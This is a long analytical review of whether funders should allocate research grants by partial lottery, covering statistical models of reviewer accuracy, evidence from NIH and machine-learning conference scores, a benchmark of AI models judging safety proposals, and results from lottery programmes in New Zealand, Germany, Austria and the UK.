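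There is some evidence that reviewers dislike risk. Wang cites Azoulay and Greenblatt, who found that reviewers of grant renewals at the US National Institutes of Health seem to penalise researchers who change direction. Wang also cites work by Lane and colleagues in which negative information from one reviewer disproportionately affected a group's evaluation.

If risky projects divide reviewers, a funder might look for them by choosing proposals with widely spread scores. In Wang's data, this method had no clear advantage over choosing at random, and it did worse than choosing by average score. But Wang measured success by average citation percentile, which again understates how far the most-cited work exceeds the rest. Wang warns that finding no effect on the mean does not rule out an effect on the tail.

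### Errors with heavier tails than value

Reviewers' errors can also have heavy tails, and then very high scores may mean little. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem in the training of language models on an imperfect measure of what people want. One part of their work applies to selection of any kind. Suppose that a project's estimated value is its true value *V* plus an independent error *X*, and that the funder accepts only projects with an estimate of at least *t*. They prove that

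E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞

when three conditions hold. *V* has a finite mean. *X* is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. And the tail of *V* is thinner than the tail of *X* by more than a factor of *t*. As the bar rises, the accepted projects eventually become no better than average.

This happens because an extreme estimate requires either an extreme error or an extreme success. If extreme errors are much more common, almost every top estimate comes from an error about an ordinary project. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors instead have very light tails, such as those of a bell curve, the average value of the accepted projects grows without limit as the bar rises, as long as *V* has no upper limit.

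Few funders accept only the most extreme estimates, and the damage can be small at an ordinary funding line. Suppose that reviewers estimate 990 of 1,000 proposals perfectly but give extremely high scores to ten others at random. The ten highest scorers are then a random sample of projects, but the top 200 contain only those ten errors and the 190 best of the other proposals. With a *σ* of 2, ten grants to the top scorers would have a gain of 1, while ten drawn at random from the top 200 would have a gain of 4.4. In this case a draw does better than a ranking even if review is free. Bypass, which funds the highest scorers directly, may therefore be the riskiest part of a partial lottery when scores contain rare, huge errors.

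Grant panels have some protection, because on a scale from 1 to 6 one overenthusiastic reviewer can't raise the average by much, and a funder can recheck a surprising score or use the median. The danger is greater when a funder ranks projects by numerical estimates of impact, since one mistaken assumption can make an estimate a thousand times too high. But such errors often multiply the true value instead of adding to it. If both the value and the error are lognormal, taking logarithms gives the original model again, in which higher scores always mean higher expected value.

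The theorem also holds with *V* and *X* exchanged. If true value has a much heavier tail than the error, top estimates come almost entirely from real successes. A funder who believes that returns are extremely heavy-tailed therefore has some reason to trust high scores more, unless the errors have even heavier tails.

If errors are independent of true value, ranking can be useless but can't do worse than chance on average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post with proofs of the two results, explains that for any fixed error, a project passes the bar only if its true value is above some level, and selecting such projects can't lower the average true value. The post also shows that ranking can do worse than chance when the size of the error depends on the project, even if the evaluator is unbiased.

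Suppose, for example, that 90 proposals are worth 1 each and reviewers score them correctly. Another ten are harmful and worth −5 each, but reviewers find them hard to judge and score them either −15 or +5 with equal probability. Their expected score is −5, so the reviewers are unbiased, yet about five of the harmful proposals score +5 and top the ranking. A full lottery would yield 0.4 per grant on average, while funding those five would yield −5 per grant. In AI safety, where funders worry about projects that are persuasive but harmful, this may be a more realistic danger than independent errors. A lottery makes the harm less likely but doesn't remove it, and better screening for harm would help more.

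### More attempts

If a few rare successes matter most, a funder may want to make as many attempts as possible. A lottery does not by itself add attempts, because 20 grants fund 20 projects however the funder chooses the winners. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados use broad funding as a stand-in for exposure to unpredictable breakthroughs, but the expected value of a randomly chosen project is just the average of the pool, no matter how heavy the tail is.

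A lottery can fund more projects only if it frees money or time. At a *ρ* of 0.3 and a *σ* of 2, a full lottery would have to fund 40 projects to match the value of 20 chosen by ranking. A draw from the top 40% would need about 25. Savings on reviewers' fees alone are unlikely to pay for five extra grants of significant size.

Grantmakers' time is already scarce in AI safety, so saving time may matter more. The research organisation FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. Suppose a team has time to choose only ten projects carefully, at a gain of 2.02 each, but could sort quickly and draw 20 at a gain of 1.59 each. The ten grants would be worth about 20 average projects, and the 20 grants about 32. Most of the benefit comes from using money that would otherwise go unspent, so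 the advantage shrinks if the funder can spend that money just as well next year.

When reading time is the limit, the draw should usually come first. Suppose the funder draws 50 of the 100 applications at random, reads only those and funds the best 20. The winners are the top 40% of a random half, so their expected value is 1.59 times the average. Reading all 100, finding the top 40 and drawing 20 of them would give the same expected value and the same chance of funding the best project, about 35%, but would take twice as much reading. However, a funder that reads every application can still choose to fund an outstanding one without a draw, while a funder that draws first never sees half of them.

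Reviewers with fewer applications might also judge them better. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) models a journal or conference that rejects some papers at random before review. Keeping a share *w* of the papers multiplies the noise in the scores by *w* to the power *β*, where *β* measures how strongly workload affects accuracy. Random rejection improves the published papers only when *β* and the original noise are high enough. In most of the paper's calculations *β* is 8, so removing 10% of papers cuts the noise by 57%. That effect seems too large to expect on most grant panels.

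In the lognormal model, halving the number of applications would have to raise *ρ* from 0.3 to 0.56 to match a full ranking of all 100. If reviewers used the time saved to give each remaining proposal eight reviews instead of four, *ρ* would probably reach only about 0.35. This assumes that a single review has a reliability of 0.2, near the low end of what the Norwegian funders had. The gain would rise from 1.59 to 1.67, still well below the 2.02 from ranking all 100. Tang and colleagues find that the best policy puts only the weaker papers into the lottery, which is close to ordinary screening.

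### Learning from unusual grants

A grant can be worth making for what the funder would learn from it, even if its own expected value is low. Suppose familiar work yields 1 per grant, while a new line of work has a 10% chance of yielding 4 per grant and otherwise yields nothing. The new line's expected value is 0.4, so a funder that ranks proposals for one round at a time will always turn it down. But if a single trial grant revealed whether the new line works, the funder would have a 10% chance of gaining 3 on each later grant by switching, or 0.3 on average. The trial gives up 0.6 in expected value, so it is worth making if the funder could switch more than two later grants. A draw would fund such a trial only by accident, as in Avin's landscape.

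Heavy tails make this kind of learning slow. A trial grant rarely reveals the average value of a line of work if most of that value comes from a few successes. Suppose a funder estimates the value of a new area by averaging the results of its grants there, and wants a standard error of 25% of the true average. It needs about five grants when *σ* is 0.5 and about 860 when *σ* is 2. Exploration is therefore most practical where early signs are informative, such as whether an experiment works or whether anyone watches a series of videos.

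A small draw could also help a funder measure *ρ*, which most of these comparisons depend on. A funder that supports only high-scoring proposals never learns what the low-scoring ones would have achieved. It could set aside some grants for a draw among all proposals that pass a check for harm, then compare the results with the original scores. With about 100 such grants, it could estimate *ρ* with a standard error of 0.1, barely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.1. It would also need a credible way to judge how much each finished project was worth.

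## How well reviewers predict which proposals succeed

The advantage of ranking proposals over drawing them at random depends on *ρ*, the predictive validity of the scores (their correlation with projects' later value). In the lognormal model with very unequal returns, a *ρ* of 0.3 doubled the value of the grants compared with a random draw, while a *ρ* of 0.1 added 30%. If reviewers' errors are unrelated to a project's later value, *ρ* can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. At the least reliable Norwegian funder, five reviews would have a combined reliability of about 0.52, which allows a *ρ* of up to 0.72. But reviewers can also agree about qualities that don't affect success, so the true *ρ* could be anywhere below that limit. Measuring it requires data on the projects' later results.

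Most studies measure a proposal's results by citations, which are easy to count but a rough guide to value. Noise in this measure lowers the measured correlation between reviewers' scores and results, just as noise in the scores does.

### Grants that won funding

The result that looks worst for reviewers comes from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Wang describes a study in which Lauer and colleagues (2015) tested whether percentile ranks from peer review predicted which of 6,873 grants, funded by the institute over thirty years, would produce a paper among the most cited 10%. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful grant had a better rank than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, was 0.52. Tossing a coin would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. In a smaller study of 1,492 of the institute's heart research grants, Danthi and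 colleagues (2014) found that citations did not rise steadily with better ranks on any measure they tried.

Li and Agha (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion with far more data. They analysed over 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the heart institute, and found that grants with better percentile scores were more productive. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with a percentile of 20 or better, roughly the top fifth of applications, because NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this range, the scores predicted productivity hardly better than chance, and the typical grant with a better score produced about as much as the typical grant with a worse one.

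The two analyses are compatible. In a sample this large, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, and any correlation shrinks when researchers look at a narrower range of scores. The comparison of typical grants also uses medians, which don't reflect the output of the few most productive grants in each group, the ones that matter most to a funder looking for exceptional successes.

In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the 227 projects that one programme funded from 2,063 applications. This probably understates how well the scores predict citations, because funding only 11% of applicants left a narrow range of scores to study. But projects with similar scores had widely varying results, and 227 projects are too few for a precise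 estimate. Wang also cites Guthrie and colleagues (2018), who reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. They found that its best-documented effect was a bias against innovative work.

Fang and Casadevall compare reviewers to fund managers, who rarely beat the stock market for long. They cite a study in which only two of 2,862 funds stayed in the top quarter for five years in a row. The comparison is weaker than it looks because share prices already reflect what investors know. A promising company costs more, so a random pick is about as good a bargain as a careful one. Grant proposals aren't priced this way, since a brilliant project and a mediocre one may both ask for $200,000. A reviewer with even a little insight can therefore get more for the same money.

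### What the rejected applications would add

Reviewers score every application, but only funded projects produce results to compare with the scores, and most low-scoring proposals aren't funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that a correlation between scores and results among funded grants is therefore not a valid test of how well the scores predict. Funders do make exceptions for some low-scoring proposals, but not at random. If staff fund one because they know something good about it, it will probably do better than its score suggests, which makes the scores look less useful than they are. Projects also often change after review, when the funder negotiates the budget and the plan, so the results may not reflect the proposal that reviewers scored.

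The bell-curve assumptions of the lognormal model give a rough idea of how much this matters. If reviewers with a *ρ* of 0.3 chose the top 20% of applications, the area under the curve among the funded grants alone would be about 0.57. Lauer and colleagues found 0.52, which would correspond to a *ρ* of about 0.1 among all applications. The lack of data on rejected applications can therefore explain part of the poor result, but probably not all of it. Reviewers at the heart institute could have had a *ρ* of 0.3 only if citations were a very noisy measure of what the grants achieved.

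The 2009 US stimulus let the same institute fund 165 grants that ranked a little below its usual cutoff, alongside 458 that met it. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues (2015) used this natural experiment to compare the two groups and found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars.

The study was too small to show that the funding line is arbitrary, although supporters of lotteries can cite its result as evidence of that. Suppose the institute normally funded the top 15% of applications and the stimulus funded the next 10%. With a *ρ* of 0.1, the two groups would differ by only 0.07 standard deviations, which is less than the standard error of 0.09 for groups of this size. With a *ρ* of 0.3, the difference would be 0.21, just large enough to detect. The extra grants were also shorter and smaller, so measuring impact per dollar makes them look better if the first dollars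 of a grant achieve more than the last.

### Ten thousand rejected papers

Scientific conferences avoid part of this problem because a rejected paper still exists and other researchers can cite it. Wang used the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Three to five reviewers score each submission. Wang took the 10,625 papers that were rejected from 2017 to 2024 and had at least two scores. This sample excludes 2020 because that year's scoring scale had only four values.

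Wang then asked which of these rejected papers a conference should have accepted with a few more places. The largest expansion was 10% of the number accepted each year, or 686 extra papers in total. Wang ranked the rejects by several rules and compared each rule's picks with a random draw of the same size from the same rejects. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile after two years among all submissions from the same year.

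| Rule for choosing among the rejects | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most varied scores | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by average score clearly beat the lottery. The gain was larger with fewer places to fill, reaching 10.7 points for an expansion of 1%. It was also larger, at 11.1 points, when Wang counted citations over three years, which excluded the most recent conferences.

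A gain of 6.6 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores and outcomes both followed bell curves, a correlation of about 0.13 would produce that gain, and a correlation of about 0.2 would produce the three-year result. Both correlations are among rejected papers only. If the rejects were the lowest-scoring 60% of papers, the correlation among all papers would be about 0.2 at two years and 0.3 at three. Reviewers of machine-learning papers thus seem to predict outcomes somewhat better than the heart institute's panels, though still not well.

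Much of that advantage may come from judging finished papers instead of plans. A rejected paper with high scores may also be published elsewhere sooner, partly because the next reviewers like the same things, and so start collecting citations earlier.

Wang could find later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Coverage was about 97% for conferences up to 2021 and between 55% and 61% for those since. When Wang filled the gaps under three different assumptions, the gain from ranking by average score stayed between 5.1 and 9.9 points. But all three assumptions could be wrong, and a check of 150 papers without a match left most of them unresolved.

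The comparison also favours ranking because Wang's lottery drew from all the rejects, including the worst. Some of the 6.6 points would therefore come from avoiding papers that a partial lottery would also have screened out.

An average percentile also can't show whether a rule finds the rare papers that matter most. If a rule missed one paper at the 99th percentile and picked one at the 50th instead, its average over 686 papers would fall by 0.07 points, too little to notice, but the lost paper might have had more citations than hundreds of the others together. Lauer's measure, a paper in the top tenth, is closer to the tail, though a funder looking for a one-in-a-hundred success would want a stricter threshold.

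Track records may be slightly more useful for predicting exceptional results. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados found that researchers with stronger records in one five-year period had better typical results in the next, and better results at the upper end. The number of papers researchers published was much more stable than how often they were cited, so a good record predicts continued output more reliably than it predicts important work.

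### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The idea is that averaging reviewers' scores works against bold proposals that one person loves and the others don't understand. Golden tickets resemble the wild cards that German and Austrian jurors seldom used. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal per round. The US National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 includes plans for trials.

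In part of a Swiss grant round, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line. Nobody had tested whether such proposals do better than others with the same average score. Barnett and colleagues (2018) looked for a link between reviewer disagreement and citations in the 227 funded projects that Gallo and colleagues studied, and found none. But they pointed out that most proposals with only one enthusiastic reviewer would have missed the funding line and so would not be in the sample.

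Wang's rejected papers don't have this gap. To find papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, Wang subtracted the second-highest score from the highest and adjusted the difference for the average score and the number of reviewers. Choosing by this measure did no better than a lottery and 7.8 points worse than choosing by the average score. An equivalence test found its results to be within five points of the lottery's, although Wang set that margin after seeing preliminary results.

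The highest single score was a good predictor in the table, but this doesn't by itself support golden tickets, because a paper with one very high score usually has a high average too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average could explain, the gain in prediction disappeared.

Another test compared pairs of rejected papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one of the two had a reviewer who wanted to accept it. For example, if the conference usually accepts papers with an average of 6, a paper with scores of 3, 4 and 8 could be paired with one that had three scores of 5. Across 698 pairs, papers with a supporter ended up 0.2 percentile points higher, well within the margin of error.

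So the enthusiast's score seems to be mostly error once the other scores are known. This is evidence against using scores to pick out minority favourites, but a real golden ticket might work better. A reviewer with only one ticket has to think hard about where to use it, and may know things about a proposal that they can't express as a number from 1 to 10. Wang suggests that Villum Fonden could test this by following the proposals its reviewers have funded with golden tickets. Any advantage in the extreme tail, which is the main reason for having golden tickets, would also be hard to detect in Wang's averages.

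### Judging AI safety proposals

Nobody seems to have tracked how AI safety proposals turned out after reviewers scored them. The nearest evidence is on whether people in the field agree about which proposals are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can choose between safety research proposals as experienced researchers would, and also measures how much the researchers agreed with each other.

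Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and each proposal was scored by four of them. A score of 1 meant the proposal was no better than typical output from a language model, and 5 meant it was comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

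Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a reliability of about 0.1 for a single rating, roughly half that of the least reliable Norwegian funder. After discussion, agreement was 68% among raters who reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time or a better-matched reviewer would prevent many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different beliefs about how AI systems behave, such as how well a technique will carry over to new situations, and only results can resolve these. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently,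 and they may still disagree after seeing the results.

Reviewers in a real grant round may agree more than these did. The schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it, and a reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The proposals were also probably more alike than the applications a funder receives, because one AI system wrote them all and several rounds of filtering removed the weaker ones.

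For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. By sampling scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, they estimated that other experts would make the same choice 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The pairs were chosen for being clear, so these figures don't show how often safety researchers agree across all comparisons.

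The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, gave the expert's answer 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models are meaningless.

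These results give little support to a funder that wants to replace expert ranking with a cheap AI ranking. But the test measured only how closely models matched the experts, and a model that disagreed with ten researchers might be wrong or might lack a bias that they share. Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals in the test to see which ones would succeed.

Research on ordinary grants has the same weakness when it treats a panel's decision as the truth. Wang cites Sorrell and colleagues (2018), who found that the average of several reviewers' scores predicted a funding board's decision much better (area under the curve 0.75) than one reviewer's score did (0.62). Adding reviewers beyond the fourth made little difference. These findings can help a funder predict its board's decisions, but those decisions could still be wrong.

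### Removing weak work and ranking good work

Supporters of partial lotteries often hold that experts can weed out poor proposals but can't rank the good ones. The safety researchers fit this pattern. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs of proposals that a confident rater had placed at least two points apart, agreement rose from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. Panel discussion also seems mainly to remove proposals. In a study by Carpenter and colleagues (2015), it moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often from above to below.

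Yet any imperfect judge would show this pattern, even one whose scores were equally informative at every level. With a *ρ* of 0.3 in the bell-curve model, a proposal from the top tenth by score turns out better than one from the bottom tenth 78% of the time, but better than one from the next tenth down only 56% of the time, because the top two tenths differ less in average quality.

The case for drawing lots among all fundable proposals needs the stronger claim that scores stop being informative near the top. The reanalysis by Fang and colleagues supports this claim, because the scores of over 100,000 well-rated grants predicted little. Wang's papers are evidence against it. The gains from ranking at all four sizes of expansion, from about 70 papers to 686, fit a correlation of between 0.12 and 0.15, so the scores stayed informative up to the top of the rejected pool. But the top of that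 pool is only the middle of all submissions, so this is weak evidence about the papers the conference accepted.

Reviewers are therefore more dependable at removing weak work than at ranking good proposals, but the evidence doesn't show that their scores for good proposals are worthless. A *ρ* of around 0.1 for grants fits most of these studies, and a value nearer 0.3 is possible where reviewers can see early results. If returns are as unequal as in the lognormal model with a *σ* of 2, even small differences in how well reviewers predict success matter. At a *ρ* of 0.3, the top-scoring tenth of proposals would be worth almost 60% more on average than the second tenth, even though a proposal from the top tenth would beat one from the second only 56% of the time. At a *ρ* of 0.1, the top tenth would be worth about 16% more, and a funder making small grants could easily spend that much on identifying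 them.

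## What happened when funders drew lots

Some funders have run partial lotteries for long enough to have results. The most useful result would be a direct measure of *R* − *D*, how much better a panel's choices turn out than a random draw from the same pool. Only one of the five best-documented programmes made that comparison. Most of the others introduced the draw together with other changes, such as anonymous review or shorter forms, any of which could explain their results.

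| Programme | What researchers compared | What differed besides the draw |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Explorer Grants | Winners and losers of the same draw | Nothing, apart from the money |
| Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! | The jury's picks and projects drawn from the same pool | Nothing |
| Austria's 1000 Ideas | Its applicants and applicants for ordinary grants | Anonymity, shorter forms, smaller grants, a call for risky ideas |
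| British Academy's Small Research Grants | Rounds before and after the lottery began | The number and mix of applicants |
| Germany's Freiraum | Rounds before and after, and an imagined conventional round | A short first form, more reviewers per proposal |

### New Zealand: a trial of the money

New Zealand's Health Research Council awards grants of NZ$150,000 each by drawing lots among all the proposals that its panels pass. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) give the figures for the first seven rounds in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Panels rejected 308 of the 394 applications, about ten times as many as the 30 that passed and then lost the draw. The council funded the other 56, including every proposal that passed in 2016 and 2018.

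Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, treated the draw as a randomised trial. They followed 88 researchers who had reached it, winners and losers, for an average of 3.8 years. For each outcome they estimated a rate ratio, the winners' rate divided by the losers'.

| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
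| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the grant made no difference. Both estimates are close to 1, but the intervals are so wide that winning could have cut a researcher's publications by a third or raised them by almost 40%. In an announcement by HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, Philip Clarke, one of the team, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. A grant of this size may be too small to change a researcher's total output much within four years, and some of the applicants who lost the draw probably found money elsewhere.

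Supporters of lotteries could easily misread this result as showing that a draw chooses as well as a panel. Let *Y*₁ be what a researcher would achieve with a grant and *Y*₀ what the same researcher would achieve without one. Then

effect of a grant = average *Y*₁ in the pool − average *Y*₀ in the pool

gain from choosing = average *Y*₁ among the panel's favourites − average *Y*₁ in the pool

Barnett pointed out in 2016 that a draw gives a clean estimate of a grant's effect. For a single grant, the gain from choosing is *R* − *D*. New Zealand's trial can't measure this gain, because the panels never chose the applications they thought best.

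*Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) gives an example from outside research funding. Sweden and the Netherlands have drawn lots for places on medical degrees, and such draws let researchers find that having a doctor in the family prolongs life. This finding is not evidence on whether an admissions panel would have picked better doctors.

### The Volkswagen Foundation: the jury against the draw

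The Volkswagen Foundation compared projects chosen by its jury with projects drawn by lot from the same pool. Its programme for bold research ideas, Experiment!, received over 5,000 applications between 2013 and 2020–21 and made 183 grants, some of them before the lottery began in 2017. Ulrike Bischler, a programme director at the foundation, presented the results to other funders. DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, summarised her talk in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*. According to the summary, the two groups of projects had very similar publications, patents, later funding and effects on careers.

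This is the most direct evidence in favour of drawing lots, but it is the funder's own account, and the summary gives no effect sizes. The groups were also small. The jury usually picked 15 to 20 proposals a round, so four years of lotteries would produce perhaps 70 projects in each group. In the lognormal model with a *ρ* of 0.3 and a *σ* of 2, 20 grants chosen by ranking were worth 27% more than 20 drawn by lot from the top 40 proposals. On a logarithmic scale, however, the two groups differ by 0.13 standard deviations, which is less than the standard error of 0.17 for two groups of 70. The foundation could therefore easily have found very similar results even if the jury's choices were worth a quarter more than the lottery's. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 1,200 projects in each group.

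The lottery seemed to change who won. More grants went to early-career researchers, women and small fields. A change in the pool is an unlikely explanation, because the applicants had much the same profile as before. Anonymity is also an unlikely explanation, because the jury's picks came from anonymous proposals too. The jury had probably favoured larger fields and experienced applicants, while the draw spread the grants more in proportion to the pool. The foundation found no clear difference in the quality of the resulting research.

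### Austria: more varied results

The Austrian Science Fund, which awards about half of its 1000 Ideas grants by lot, commissioned an outside evaluation of the programme's first five calls. These calls brought in 1,135 applications and led to 107 grants averaging about €150,000. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared these applicants with applicants for the fund's ordinary project grants.

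If the programme supported risky research, its results should vary more. Vingre and colleagues therefore measured how much researchers' citations varied after the funding decision, adjusting for field and for each researcher's usual level. The table gives the standard deviations.

| | 1000 Ideas | Ordinary grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 3.01 | 2.45 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.97 | 2.52 |

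Citations clearly varied more among researchers with a 1000 Ideas grant than among those with an ordinary one. Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the programme, because the same difference among unfunded applicants was not statistically significant. But that difference was 0.45, compared with 0.56 among funded applicants, so the programme seems mainly to attract researchers whose citations vary a lot whether or not they win. The measure also covers all of a researcher's papers from those years, including work unrelated to the grant.

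Funded researchers' average citations did not rise relative to either unfunded applicants or winners of ordinary grants. The clearest effect was that, after the award, their papers drew on a wider range of fields than those of unfunded applicants. This is an effect of getting the grant, and the comparison combines projects picked by the jury with those chosen by lot.

Vingre and colleagues also found that, under the lottery, past citations mattered less for success and signs of novelty in an applicant's earlier papers mattered more. When the comparison is with ordinary grants, anonymity could explain much of the weaker effect of citations, since reviewers who don't know who wrote a proposal can't easily reward a reputation. A fair draw gives every proposal in the pool the same odds, so it can remove a jury's penalty for unusual work but can't favour such work. Any actual preference for novelty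 would have to come from the earlier screening or from luck. Few proposals reached the draw, and Vingre and colleagues treat the result as indicative.

Around a quarter of awardees missed their original aims, according to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*. In the evaluation, 21% of the 56 awardees who answered the question said they had missed their aims, but another 45% said their projects were still running. Among those with finished projects, the share was almost 40%. Several awardees described their failures as useful, and one wrote that they had got "nearly everything wrong" in the proposal but still found surprising results.

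The draw didn't cause the high failure rate, which fits a programme for risky research. Winners and unfunded applicants were about equally likely to say that their idea had a significant chance of failing (80% and 82%), so the call had already attracted risky proposals before anyone drew lots. The evaluators also didn't ask holders of ordinary grants how often their projects failed.

The programme may also have produced some large successes. In one project, switching off a single gene in mice with cerebral malaria raised their survival from 0% to 100%. The fund (FWF) said in its response to the evaluation that it would keep the programme separate from its other grants and retain the option of a draw.

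### The British Academy: twice as many applicants

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots for its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw decides among the roughly 60% that pass. A round attracted about 600 applications before the change and more than 1,100 by early 2025. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy received over 1,200 applications and made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. A proposal that passes the threshold therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of being funded.

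Applications might have risen without the switch, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants scheme with two of the academy's fellowships. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the fellowships from the change in the small grants, so anything affecting all three schemes equally cancels out. They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

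The British Academy's figures in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) help separate the effect of the draw from the effect of the new applicants.

| Researchers' background | Share of applications, before → after | Share of awards, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

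Both groups' share of awards grew, but only by as much as their share of applications. Before the lottery, Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications, and it still is. The lottery seems to have changed the results by persuading more people from these groups to apply, and there is little sign that it improved their chances once they applied. The remaining gap probably arises at the quality threshold, since a random draw could produce one only by chance.

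The academy wanted to reduce the burden on both reviewers and applicants. The Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says the burden on reviewers has fallen. But the number of applicants has doubled, so they spend less time writing in total only if each application now takes less than half as long as before.

In Adda and Ottaviani's model, noisier selection attracts more weak applicants. The pass rate has held steady at about 60% since the lottery began, which suggests that application quality is not continually getting worse, but it would not show a drop at the start of the trial. Nobody knows yet how the projects have turned out. The grants last up to two years, and the academy has extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

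### Freiraum: a draw before any review

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education draws lots before peer review. Its Freiraum programme funds new ideas in university teaching, not research, with grants of up to €400,000. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the programme's two lottery rounds in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible. It drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Of those invited, 461 did so, and 152 won grants after peer review.

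Luebber and colleagues estimate that the round cost €4.19 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.13 million they estimate for a hypothetical conventional round. To estimate the conventional round's cost, they asked applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal if there had been no draw. People may overestimate this, and only 16% of applicants took part in the survey. The round would have saved nothing if only about a third as many people would have written full proposals as the researchers assumed.

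Outlines took up most of the time in the lottery round. Applicants estimated that they and their colleagues spent almost 11 hours on an outline and 72 on a full proposal, which comes to about 65,000 hours for all the outlines and 33,000 for all the full proposals. If two reviewers had each spent ten minutes on every eligible outline, they would have added only about 1,900 hours, or 2%. Most of the saving therefore comes from asking only 500 people for full proposals. A funder could get much of the same saving by choosing the 500 on a quick reading instead of by lottery, although applicants would probably work harder on an outline that someone was going to judge.

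Women's share of the grants rose from 38% in 2022 to about 47% in the lottery rounds, which Luebber and colleagues report as a 23% increase in funded projects from female applicants. However, the number of women who won grants fell from about 89 in 2022 to about 72 in 2024, because the total number of grants fell from 234 to 152.

The 2022 comparison round also differed from ordinary peer review, because the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals and then closed the call. This rule favours people who can drop other work to write. Women's share of applicants rose from 41% to 45% when short outlines replaced the first-come rule, and the outlines may have caused that rise. A draw can't systematically favour women, so any further increase must have come from who completed full proposals, how reviewers judged them or chance. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to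 17.8 percentage points for the 2024 increase.

Luebber and colleagues could not assess the quality of the proposals. Reviewers said the quality was about what they had expected, but they saw only the proposals that won the draw, so they could not compare them with those that lost.

### What applicants thought, and what they did

Applicants who have won a lottery are more likely to approve of it. In New Zealand's survey, 78% of winners found the draw acceptable for Explorer Grants, compared with 44% of the applicants whom panels had declined. The 50 people who answered in 2019 before they knew their results are probably the best guide, and 74% of them approved. Support was lower for using lotteries to award other kinds of grant, with 40% of all respondents in favour and 37% against. Several respondents wanted the council to fund outstanding proposals directly and draw lots only among the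 rest.

In Austria, 81% of winners and 57% of unfunded applicants accepted the draw for 1000 Ideas, although about half of each group thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects. Both surveys probably overstate support, because fewer than a third of unsuccessful applicants replied.

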